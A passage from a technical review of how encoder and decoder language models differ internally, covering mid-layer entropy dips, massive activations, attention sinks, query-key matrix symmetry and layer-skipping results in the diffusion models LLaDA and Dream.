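p = (M + αR) / (M + R).

If the tokens span r directions, the entropy is greatest when the remaining 1 − p is spread evenly over the other r − 1. This gives the upper limit

S ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1).

As the first token's activation grows, p approaches 1 and all three terms approach zero. In Pythia-410M, the measured entropy almost equalled this limit in the middle layers.

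Suppose that a text has 99 tokens of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Their entropy is ln 99, or 4.60 nats. Now add a first token at right angles to all of them. If its length is 100, then M = 10,000, R = 99 and α = 0, so p = 10,000/10,099 = 0.990. The entropy is

0.010 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.10.

| Length of the first token | Top share | Entropy of all 100 tokens | Entropy of the other 99 |
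|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 10 | 0.503 | 2.98 | 4.60 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.10 | 4.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0015 | 4.60 |

The entropy of the whole text falls almost to zero, although the other 99 tokens have not changed and no information about them has been lost. Once one token dominates, prompt entropy also barely distinguishes between complete spread and complete collapse among the others. With a first token of length 100, the entropy is 0.10 if the other 99 are completely spread out and 0.055 if they all have the same hidden state, even though in the second case the model has lost every distinction between them.

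Centring a pooled sample does not solve the problem. Suppose a batch of 4,096 hidden states comes from eight texts of 512 tokens each. If the hidden states of the eight first tokens have length 100 and point in the same direction, while the others have length 1 and point in many directions, the top share is still about 0.95 after centring. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not mention leaving out first tokens, so these tokens could also have produced their bell-shaped profiles. Massive activations also occur at matching depths. According to *House of Cards* (2024), they emerge after several early layers and decrease near the last.

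### Removing the extreme vector

To test whether the long vector causes the dip, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the feed-forward network in LLaMA3-8B's first layer from changing the first token. The token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They label these entropy values both as bits and as normalised entropy, so the difference between the values is more informative than the values themselves.

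In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the long vector forms in more than one stage. Blocking one stage restored some of the entropy, and blocking all of them removed the dip. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the correlation because they show what happens when the first token is changed.

However, these tests do not show exactly how spread out the other tokens are in a normal model. Every later token can attend to the first one, so changing it at the start alters the computation for the whole text. A simpler complementary test would leave the model unchanged and omit the first token when calculating the entropy.

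Omitting only the first token may not be enough in some models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found massive activations in LLaMA2-7B on both the starting token and a full stop. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' theorem assumes a single extreme token, but they point out that several such tokens would also confine most of the total squared length to a few directions.

### Does compression make the middle layers more useful?

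Skean and colleagues connected the dip to the quality of the middle layers. They tested each layer on 32 embedding tasks, which use a single vector per text to classify texts, rank them or group similar ones together. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

An earlier paper by the same group, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, gives average scores for three models:

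| Model | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| Mamba-130M | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama3-8B converted to bidirectional attention | 64.7% | 66.8% |

If researchers choose the best layer after seeing the results, it can never score below the last layer, so selection may account for part of these gains. More importantly, the 2025 study found that intermediate layers also outperform the last in BERT and Mamba, which lack Pythia's deep entropy dip, so such a dip is not necessary for the advantage.

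The 2024 paper also compared entropy with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In Llama3-8B, subjects with lower intermediate-layer entropy tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.43. Mamba2-8B showed no such relationship, and the paper suggests that Llama3 performs better because it compresses information more effectively. But Mamba2's accuracy was only 26.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the variation in its accuracy between subjects may therefore have been noise, which would hide any relationship with entropy.

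Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the embedding tests on larger decoders. Layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the network did 10% to 20% better than early or late ones, but next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. They propose that the models mix information between tokens in the early layers, compress it in the middle, and refine it for prediction at the end. Compression would help embedding tasks by removing irrelevant detail.

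Their theorem does not support that last step. It shows that a long vector for the first token lowers the entropy, even if the other tokens' vectors do not change. The middle layers may well be better for embedding tasks because of what they have computed about the text, and the long vector may appear at the same depth for a different reason.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also found the dip in entropy, but near its lowest point and just after it, the particular words in a text had the most influence and performance on meaning was weak. Representations separated clearly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. The middle of a network covers many layers, so its good average performance does not imply that the most compressed layer is the best.

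### What this means for the contrast with encoders

BERT's steady high entropy implies that no single token dominates its hidden states, since such a token would lower the entropy. This may be because BERT normalises the running sum itself, while Pythia, like GPT-2, normalises only a copy. Before the learned scale and offset are applied, layer normalisation gives every vector of 768 numbers the same length, √768 or about 28. The scale and offset allow some variation, but they are unlikely to make one token's vector 1,000 times as long as another's. In Pythia, nothing prevents the running sum from growing that much.

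The entropy gap between BERT-base and Pythia-410M could therefore come mostly from the position of layer normalisation, and little from the attention mask or training objective. RoBERTa and ALBERT normalise in the same place as BERT, which might help explain their flatter anisotropy profiles. Bidirectional attention does not seem to rule out extreme tokens by itself, since *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes related tokens with very large norms in vision transformers, many of which use bidirectional attention.

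No published comparison of encoders and decoders appears to omit the first token or other tokens with massive activations, so it is unclear how much of the contrast would remain without them. The difference between BERT and Pythia is real either way, but if it disappeared without the first token, it would not be evidence that decoders discard more information.

A good comparison would report the entropy with all tokens, without the first token, and without any token whose norm is far above the median. It would also treat BERT's classification and separator tokens consistently. Another option is to rescale every token to the same norm before computing the entropy, which would raise it from 0.10 to 4.61 in the example above. Including an encoder that normalises the same way as most decoders would help separate the effects of normalisation and the mask.

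The other tokens probably contribute to the dip. When Skean and colleagues replaced more and more of a text with repeated tokens, the entropy in Pythia's middle layers fell sharply, so that entropy depends on the rest of the text.

It may also be possible to remove tokens without changing the overall pattern. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), a study of how to choose layers for faster text generation, filtered tokens to make entropy more consistent between prompts. This reduced the variation between prompts by 36% to 48%, depending on depth, but the profile across layers stayed the same. The filter was not designed to isolate massive activations, and the study covered only decoders, so it does not settle whether the contrast with encoders depends on one token.

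Skean and colleagues (2024) found that prompt entropies in some middle layers of transformers clustered around two values, most clearly on medical questions. Prompt length, the apparent difficulty of the questions and overlap with the training text did not explain the two groups. An average over prompts can hide such a split, so comparisons of models should also report the distribution.

### Compression in the middle of an encoder

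Bernas and colleagues found the opposite contrast, with compression in the middle of an encoder and expansion in the middle of two decoders. They compared the encoder EuroBERT-210M with the decoders Pythia-410M and SmolLM2-360M on Wikipedia text at the first layer, an intermediate layer and the last layer. The table gives the intrinsic dimension and the effective rank (roughly, the number of directions in use) for the last group of training checkpoints.

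| | EuroBERT-210M (encoder) | Pythia-410M (decoder) | SmolLM2-360M (decoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension, first layer | 67.5 | 44.9 | 43.7 |
| Intrinsic dimension, intermediate layer | 34.1 | 68.0 | 63.8 |
| Intrinsic dimension, last layer | 45.5 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Effective rank, first layer | 196.9 | 128.0 | 87.6 |
| Effective rank, intermediate layer | 7.2 | 204.4 | 213.8 |
| Effective rank, last layer | 119.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

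EuroBERT's compression developed during training. In the earliest group of checkpoints, the intermediate layer had an intrinsic dimension of 52.1 and an effective rank of 164.0, both close to the first layer's values.

Skean and colleagues found a deep mid-layer dip in the same model, Pythia-410M. The different statistics cannot fully explain the disagreement, because effective rank and matrix entropy both depend on how evenly the variation is spread over directions. The two studies also measured different activations. Skean and colleagues used hidden states, while Bernas and colleagues used feed-forward activations and re-expressed them in terms of a smaller set of learned directions. A long vector that an early layer adds remains in the later hidden states but need not appear in the feed-forward activations of a middle layer.

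Intrinsic dimension and entropy can also lead to different conclusions about the same points. Moving one point out of thousands very far away sharply lowers the entropy but barely changes the estimated intrinsic dimension, because only a few nearest-neighbour distances change.

The opposite can happen too. Imagine a closed curve in 100 dimensions whose points have the coordinates

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t).

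With enough points spread evenly along the curve, each point's neighbours lie just ahead of it or behind it, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, which would suggest extreme compression. But all 100 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the entropy has its maximum value of ln 100, or 4.61, which would suggest no compression.

In most of the EuroBERT checkpoints, a single principal component accounted for at least 70% of the variance in the intermediate layer, so the low effective rank could come from a few extreme tokens or an outlier dimension. Neither should have much effect on the intrinsic dimension, but it was also only half as large as in the first layer. EuroBERT's ordinary tokens therefore probably do occupy fewer dimensions in the middle of the network.

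The result is a counterexample to the idea that only decoders compress in their middle layers, but it comes from only three layers of one multilingual encoder, so it does not show that encoders generally compress more. Intrinsic dimension can also change during training. Razzhigaev and colleagues tracked six decoders from the Bloom, Pythia and TinyLlama families and found that their intrinsic dimension, averaged over all layers, rose sharply at first and later declined. TinyLlama-1.1B had a higher intrinsic dimension than the similarly sized Bloom-1.1B, both at its peak and at the end of training. They did not track any encoders during training, so it is unclear whether encoders go through the same two phases.

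## Attention patterns and attention weights in the two kinds of model

In a decoder, the token with the extremely long vector is usually also an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. Encoders have attention sinks too, but in different places. GPT-2's heads attend heavily to the first token of a text, and BERT's to the separator token. The weights that produce the attention differ in a more informative way. When researchers trained the same network design with each objective, masked language modelling made one of the matrices used to compute attention more symmetric than next-token prediction did.

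### Why softmax attention produces sinks

Because softmax weights sum to 1, a head that links direct objects to their verbs must distribute a full unit of attention even when the current token is not an object. If it spread this attention evenly, it would add an average of unrelated value vectors to the hidden state. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) propose in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that models learn to put the unneeded attention on particular tokens, called attention sinks. This adds little to the hidden state if the sink's value vector is short.

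Suppose a head gives 99 tokens a score of 0 and a sink a score of 8. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the sink's weight is

2,981 / (2,981 + 99) = 0.968,

and each other token gets 0.0003. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output is only 3% of the other tokens' average value vector, so the head is almost switched off. Deleting the sink would raise every other weight to 1/99, about 31 times its previous value, and switch the head back on.

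Xiao and colleagues found that such deletions can make a model's predictions much worse. They measured the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, which is lower when the model predicts text better, on a 65,000-token book. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model had access to only the most recent 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it had access to the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

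The rule that attention weights must sum to 1 probably does not fully explain sinks. If it did, relaxing the rule should remove the need for them. Xiao and colleagues relaxed it by adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which allows all the weights to be close to zero. They trained a model with 160 million parameters this way, and it still relied on several initial tokens. Its perplexity was 19.90 when they kept one initial token and 18.01 when they kept four.

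In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that sinks switch heads off. They trained Llama-style decoders with 7 billion parameters and counted a head as having a sink if some position in the first half of a text received more than 0.3 of the attention, averaged over all the tokens that attend. The share of heads with a sink, called the sink ratio, was 46.0% in the standard model. It fell to 6.4%, with the same perplexity, when each head had a gate that could scale down its output depending on the current hidden state. Gates that did not depend on the hidden state lowered it only to 41.3%. Models seem to use sinks much less when they have another way to turn a head off for a particular token.

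### Sinks in GPT-2 and BERT

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured the sink in GPT-2 small on 300 samples of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave 56% of their attention to the first position. The sink depends on the position and not on the word that occupies it. Deleting the first token's word vector made no difference, but replacing its position vector with the one for the second position reduced the share to 2%.

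GPT-2's attention sink at the first position involves the query bias, a constant vector **b** that the model adds to every query in a head. The score of token j includes the term **b**·**k**ⱼ, which is the same for every query. GPT-2's first feed-forward network turns the first position vector into one with a few massive coordinates, and the resulting keys align closely with **b**. Setting the query biases to zero cut the share of attention on the first position from 56% to 25%. But Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many models without query biases also have sinks, so this mechanism can't explain all of them.

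The main evidence on BERT comes from *What Does BERT Look At?* by Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019). They recorded the attention of all 144 heads in BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long and each containing two separators. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators, which would have received about 1.6% if attention were spread evenly across tokens. Heads in the early layers attended more to the classification token, and those in the last layers to full stops and commas. Xiao and colleagues also report a sink at BERT's separator in most layers, but they illustrate it with only one example sentence.

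Clark and colleagues conclude that attending to a separator probably serves as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. They found that over 90% of the separators' attention went to themselves and each other, whereas separators that collected information about the whole passage for other tokens should attend broadly to it. Heads with a recognisable function attended to the separator when that function did not apply. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators had very little effect on the training loss. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, adds that special tokens appear less important when one takes the lengths of the attended vectors into account, as one would expect if a sink contributes little.

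Deleting the separators could disrupt BERT as badly as deleting a sink disrupts Llama, despite the small effect on the loss. Clark and colleagues estimated the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, but deleting a sink raises all the other weights, as in the example above.

BERT's sinks may depend more on the kind of text. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very little attention to either special token when BERT processed source code. A frequent token, such as a bracket, may have served as the sink instead.

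The attention mask explains much of the difference in where sinks form. In a decoder, the first token is the only one that every token can attend to, whereas a separator at the end would be visible only to itself. In an encoder, every token can attend to any other, so any token can be a sink for the whole text. Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT uses its special tokens because they are always present and training never masks them. GPT-2's input has no such tokens by default.

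Sinks can still distort comparisons of attention. If half of the attention goes to the sink, GPT-2 will appear to attend far back in the text and BERT far ahead, even if their remaining attention is mostly local. Sun and colleagues' sink ratio would also miss a separator at the end of BERT's input, because it covers only the first half of the input. A fair comparison should search the whole input for sinks and report attention with and without them, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1.

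### Attention to later words

Some of BERT's other attention patterns are impossible under a causal mask. Clark and colleagues found five heads that gave more than half of their attention to the next token, and four that gave more than half to the previous token. In another head, a determiner such as "the" attended most to its noun in 94.3% of cases, compared with 51.7% for a rule that always picks the next word. English determiners come before their nouns, so no decoder head can attend from a determiner to its noun. A decoder head could instead attend from the noun back to the determiner.

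No single BERT head captured grammar in general. The best one identified the word that each word depends on in 34.5% of cases, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. A classifier that combined all the heads with separate word vectors reached 77%. BERT's attention therefore contains a good deal of grammatical information, but decoders may also store such information, either in attention to earlier words or in hidden states.

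### Normalisation, massive activations and sinks

Sun and colleagues traced the connection between sinks and massive activations to pre-normalisation, the arrangement in which a model such as GPT-2 normalises only a copy of the running sum. Llama's version divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its width. The following example uses a width of 4:

| Before normalisation | After normalisation |
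|---|---|
| (1000, 1, −1, 2) | (2.000, 0.002, −0.002, 0.004) |
| (1200, −3, 2, 1) | (2.000, −0.005, 0.003, 0.002) |

The two vectors differ in every coordinate, but normalisation makes them almost identical. A token with a massive activation therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and a head can learn queries that match this key.

The first token is especially likely to develop a massive activation. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary entries developed one when placed first. Sun and colleagues explain that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it the same way whatever follows. Full stops and line breaks can behave similarly because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves. BERT's separators also attend almost entirely to separators, although no mask forces them to. Sinks in both kinds of model may share this isolation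 from the rest of the text.

Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks require massive activations by changing one part of their decoder at a time and retraining it from scratch.

| Change to the decoder | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-normalisation) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each step's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
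| A squashing function applied to each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three changes to normalisation greatly reduced the massive activations but left most of the sinks in place, so sinks can occur without massive activations. Training only on predictions late in the text instead increased the largest activation tenfold and reduced the sink ratio to 13.0%. This result is less secure, because Sun and colleagues measured sinks on 64-token texts and the model had never been trained to make predictions so early in a text. They also do not report how much the results vary between random seeds, although the largest differences are probably too big to be noise.

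These results matter for comparing GPT-2 with BERT, which normalises the running sum itself (post-normalisation). BERT still has strong sinks, so the two models could differ greatly in matrix entropy even if their attention were equally concentrated.

This is an inference from experiments on decoders alone, and none of Sun and colleagues' variants normalised the running sum as BERT does. ModernBERT, an encoder with pre-normalisation released in 2024, would be a better test, but published measurements of its sinks are hard to find. If it had massive activations like a decoder's, normalisation would be the likelier cause of the contrast between BERT and GPT-2. If it had sinks without massive activations, the mask or the training objective would be a more plausible cause.

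### The combined query-key matrix

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, looked for a difference in the attention weights themselves. A model computes queries and keys with two matrices, **W**q and **W**k, but only their product affects the scores. Ignoring biases and the division by √d, the score that token i gives to token j is

**x**ᵢᵀ **W** **x**ⱼ, where **W** = **W**q**W**kᵀ

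and **x**ᵢ and **x**ⱼ are the vectors that enter the attention step. Studying the product avoids a problem with studying queries and keys separately, because one could change **W**q and **W**k in compensating ways without affecting any score.

Each time the model uses context token j to predict target token i, training changes **W** by an amount proportional to

βᵢⱼ **x**ᵢ**x**ⱼᵀ.

The number βᵢⱼ reflects how much changing the attention from i to j would have affected the prediction error. The matrix **x**ᵢ**x**ⱼᵀ has rank one, which means all its rows are multiples of one vector, **x**ⱼ.

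In masked language modelling, "sleeping" can help to predict "bats", and "bats" can help to predict "sleeping" when the program hides that word instead. The pair then contributes

βᵢⱼ **x**ᵢ**x**ⱼᵀ + βⱼᵢ **x**ⱼ**x**ᵢᵀ.

If the two coefficients are about equal, this sum is nearly symmetric, so swapping its rows and columns barely changes it. In next-token prediction, "bats" can help predict "sleeping" but not the reverse, so only one of the two terms appears.

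To simplify the derivation, Saponati and colleagues leave out the softmax and layer normalisation and assume without proof that the coefficients are similar. They also treat **x**ᵢ as representing the word to be predicted. In the lower layers of an encoder it mostly represents a mask token, and in a decoder it represents the word before the target. The assumption should become more realistic in higher layers, where hidden states contain more information about the predicted word. This might explain why later layers became more symmetric than early ones in the encoders that Saponati and colleagues trained.

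They also predict that next-token training gives **W** more unusually large columns than unusually large rows. When a column is large, one coordinate of the context token strongly affects the score. They assume that most tokens serve as context more often than as targets. Each pair has one context token and one target, so a smaller number of tokens must be targets much more often than context. The prediction therefore depends on the statistics of the text as well as the direction of training.

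### Measuring symmetry and directionality

Any square matrix **M** is the sum of a symmetric part, **M**ₛ = (**M** + **M**ᵀ)/2, and a skew-symmetric part, **M**ₙ = (**M** − **M**ᵀ)/2, which changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. Saponati and colleagues define the symmetry score as

s = 2(‖**M**ₛ‖² − ‖**M**ₙ‖²) / ‖**M**‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They state that s runs from −1 to 1, but the formula as printed runs from −2 to 2. For a symmetric matrix, **M**ₛ equals **M** and **M**ₙ is zero, which gives s = 2. Without the factor of 2, the score has the stated range and is simply the cosine similarity between the entries of **M** and those of its transpose.

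The directionality score is

d = (r − c) / (r + c),

where r is the total length of the unusually long rows and c is the total length of the unusually long columns. A row or column counts as unusually long if its length exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. Negative scores mean that large columns dominate.

The following two-by-two matrices come from tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with every β equal to 1 and a threshold of half a standard deviation.

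| Training pairs | Rows of **M** | Symmetry as printed | Symmetry without the 2 | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) as context for (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same pair in both directions | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) as context for both vectors | (0, 1), (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

A pair that counts in only one direction gives a symmetry score of 0, not a negative score. In the last row, a single token is the context for two targets, and it produces a large column only because its vector is concentrated in one coordinate. If the context vector were (0.71, 0.71), both columns would be equally long and the directionality score would be 0.

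A sink token with a massive activation has this kind of concentrated vector after normalisation. Strong directionality in a decoder could therefore come partly from its sinks and from where normalisation is placed. The symmetry score is less sensitive to individual coordinates, because rotating the whole space leaves it unchanged.

### Released models

Saponati and colleagues computed both scores for dozens of released models. The table gives the median over each model's layers.

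| Model | Kind | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| BERT-tiny | Encoder | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Original GPT | Decoder | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| GPT-2 small | Decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | Decoder | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

If the scores range from −1 to 1, the symmetric part accounts for 76% of the squared size of BERT-base's matrix and 58% of GPT-2's. If they follow the printed formula, the figures are 63% and 54%. For a large random matrix, the figure would be about 50%. The difference between the models is clear either way, though smaller under the printed formula.

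Saponati and colleagues describe both differences as consistent across models, but their tables contain exceptions. ModernBERT is barely more symmetric than Llama 2 13B, and BERT-tiny has larger columns relative to its rows than GPT-2 does. ModernBERT and Llama 2 encode position by rotating queries and keys, so **W** alone does not determine their attention scores. Decoders with symmetry scores near 0, such as Mistral and Llama 3, share keys between heads, but Llama 2 13B does not. Some of the variation may therefore come from these design choices rather than the direction of training.

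The original GPT is the closest released match for BERT-base, and both use post-normalisation. Their symmetry scores are far apart, at 0.07 for GPT and 0.51 for BERT-base. Their directionality scores differ by only 0.10, compared with 0.50 between BERT-base and GPT-2. This would make sense if bidirectional training increased symmetry and pre-normalisation contributed to GPT-2's large columns. However, ModernBERT also uses pre-normalisation and has low directionality, which is some evidence against that explanation.

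### One design trained in both modes

Saponati and colleagues then trained models with BERT's 12-layer design to predict either masked tokens or next tokens on three text collections (Wikipedia, general web pages, and online comments). Both scores are near zero in a randomly initialised model. On all three collections, the encoders' matrices became more symmetric than the decoders' during training. The decoders' matrices remained almost non-symmetric overall, with strongly skew-symmetric ones in the middle layers. They also developed larger columns than the encoders' matrices, but this difference was smaller than among the released models.

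These runs are much better evidence than the survey. The models in each trained pair have the same size, text, tokeniser, normalisation and position encoding, all of which can differ between released models. The derivation also specifies which matrix should change and in which direction, so the result is less likely to be a chance difference found by computing many statistics. The evidence is stronger for symmetry than for directionality, because the argument for symmetry needs fewer assumptions about the text and the symmetry gap is large even between BERT and the original GPT.

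The experiment does not separate the effects of the attention mask from those of the training objective. Saponati and colleagues also do not report how much the scores vary between random seeds.

A symmetric **W** does not imply that any head is symmetric. A layer's matrix is the sum of its heads' matrices, and each head has its own softmax. If one head contributes the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and another contributes the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), the sum is symmetric although neither head is. BERT's separate heads for the previous and next tokens might balance each other in this way.

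### Starting from symmetric weights

Saponati and colleagues also tested whether symmetry helps by initializing some encoders with identical query and key matrices, which makes **W** symmetric. The speed-up in the table is the share of training these encoders saved when reaching the ordinary model's final loss.

| Model and training text | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Speed-up |
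|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, comments | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 layers, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers, web pages | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers, comments | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 layers, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers, web pages | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

Symmetric initialization helped in five of the six cases, but the benefit was much smaller in the larger model. On Wikipedia, it reduced the final loss by 17% in the 4-layer model and by 4% in the 12-layer model. Saponati and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on large models.

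Symmetric initialisation may help encoders for some reason other than a match with bidirectional training. Identical query and key matrices also make each token's score with itself positive and tend to make scores between similar tokens high, which could help a decoder too. The reported comparison includes only encoders. If a symmetric start helped decoders equally, the benefit would reveal little about how the two kinds of model differ.

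Training loss is also only an indirect measure of ability, and these experiments do not compare the models on tasks such as answering questions or classifying texts. A causal model never uses the scores for later tokens, so some of the asymmetry in its **W** could have no effect on its predictions. Testing this would require training decoders with **W** kept symmetric throughout and checking which tasks, if any, they performed worse on.

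## LLaDA and Dream: large bidirectional models that generate text

BERT-base is harder to compare with modern decoders because it is much smaller and people rarely use it to write text. Masked diffusion language models avoid much of this problem. They have an encoder's bidirectional attention, but some have billions of parameters and answer questions or write code as decoders do. Research on two such models, LLaDA and Dream, suggests that a model's activations can depend as much on how its training began as on the kind of attention it uses now.

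### How masked diffusion works

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. Like BERT, it learns to recover hidden tokens, but the share of hidden tokens varies. For each training text, the program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask token with probability t. BERT's training always selects 15%. LLaDA's loss is

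L = −E[(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | the partly hidden text)],

where the sum is over the hidden positions and E is the average over texts and values of t.

The factor 1/t compensates for the number of hidden tokens, since a text with t = 0.9 has about nine times as many as one with t = 0.1. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the average negative log-probability the model assigns to whole texts, so lowering it trains the model to generate text, not just to fill occasional gaps.

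To write a response, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a row of mask tokens. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. To reduce the masked share of the response from t to s, it masks a fraction s/t of its predictions again. For a four-token response in four steps, the first step keeps one token and masks three. LLaDA usually keeps the predictions to which it gives the highest probability. The version that follows instructions can also fill in a response block by block from left to right, so a model with bidirectional attention may still be restricted in the order it writes.

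In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started instead from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a causal model, and continued training with masked diffusion and bidirectional attention. To preserve some of what Qwen had learned, they had Dream predict each token from the hidden state at the position before it, as a decoder does. Given "They found [MASK] sleeping", Dream predicts "bats" from the state at "found", whereas LLaDA predicts it from the state at the mask token. They also tuned the learning rate, because a high one quickly degraded Qwen's left-to-right knowledge.

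| | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Causal | Bidirectional | Bidirectional |
| Training objective | Next token | Next token, then hidden tokens | Hidden tokens |
| Starting weights | Random | Qwen2.5-7B | Random |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 0.58 trillion after Qwen's 18 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| Layers | 28 | 28 | 32 |
| Tokeniser | Qwen's | Qwen's | Its own |

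### How much each layer changes the hidden state

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared these three models. For each token, they calculated the cosine similarity between its hidden states after one layer and after the next. A value near 1 means the second layer barely changes the state's direction.

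In LLaDA, the cosine was above 0.95 in all of layers 1 to 13 and lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and lower values appeared as early as layers 2 to 6. Dream's profile closely followed Qwen's, although Dream uses the same kind of attention and training objective as LLaDA.

The study also compared the states of neighbouring tokens within a layer. Their cosine similarity was above 0.9 in the first half of LLaDA, while in Qwen2.5 and Dream the states changed more from token to token at every depth. Goel and colleagues conclude that LLaDA's early layers represent the text more globally and depend less on the most recent words. Cosine similarity doesn't establish this, because it doesn't measure which words a state depends on. A large value shared by all tokens would also make neighbours similar. Changing distant words and recording how much each state moves would test the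 conclusion more directly.

### Skipping layers

A high cosine between layers does not show that the second layer is unimportant. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state is 10 and the other coordinates together have length 1. If a layer keeps the large coordinate but replaces all the others with values at right angles to the old ones, the cosine is

100 / (100 + 1) = 0.99.

The layer has changed everything except one number, yet it looks almost idle.

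Goel and colleagues therefore skipped some layers, passing the hidden state on unchanged, and measured the effect on the models' answers. They chose the layers with the highest cosines, never two in a row, and did not retrain the models. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the share of the original score in brackets.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA Instruct | Dream Base | Dream Instruct | Qwen2.5 Instruct |
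|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.75 (95%) | 0.75 (101%) | 0.73 (91%) | 0.51 (82%) |
| 4 | 0.74 (94%) | 0.50 (68%) | 0.14 (18%) | 0.26 (42%) |
| 6 | 0.74 (94%) | 0.16 (22%) | 0.03 (4%) | 0.04 (6%) |

With six layers skipped, LLaDA also kept 83% to 97% of its score on three other tests of mathematics and programming, while Qwen2.5 kept 3% to 5% with four skipped. The models' different depths do not explain this gap, because the four layers were a smaller share of Qwen2.5's network (14%) than the six were of LLaDA's (19%).

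This is stronger evidence than the cosine because it shows that LLaDA's remaining layers can reach the right answer without the skipped ones. Dream helps to rule out the possibility that LLaDA withstands the skipping only because of how it generates text. Both diffusion models keep only their most confident predictions at each step, which might let them recover from damage that would make a left-to-right model fail, but Dream's instruction-following version collapsed as badly as Qwen2.5.

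Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of skipping layers, because Dream Base's scores declined more slowly than Qwen2.5 Instruct's. But those two models also differ in instruction training. With four layers skipped, Dream Instruct kept a smaller share of its score than Qwen2.5 Instruct on all four tests.

Qwen2.5's original score of 0.62 is surprisingly low, since Ye and colleagues list 91.6% for its instruction-following version on the same test. The set-up may have suited Qwen2.5 poorly, which makes its exact scores less reliable, but the fall to 0.04 is hard to explain by the set-up alone.

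LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training text and tokeniser. Qwen2.5 was trained on almost eight times as many tokens and may have learned to make fuller use of its layers, in which case skipping layers would harm it more, regardless of its attention mask. The tokeniser affects how many predictions an answer requires, and Goel and colleagues used each model's default tokeniser on tasks with long answers. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025), a study of how diffusion models use context, avoids this problem by testing LLaDA, Dream, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 only on questions whose answer is a single token in every model.

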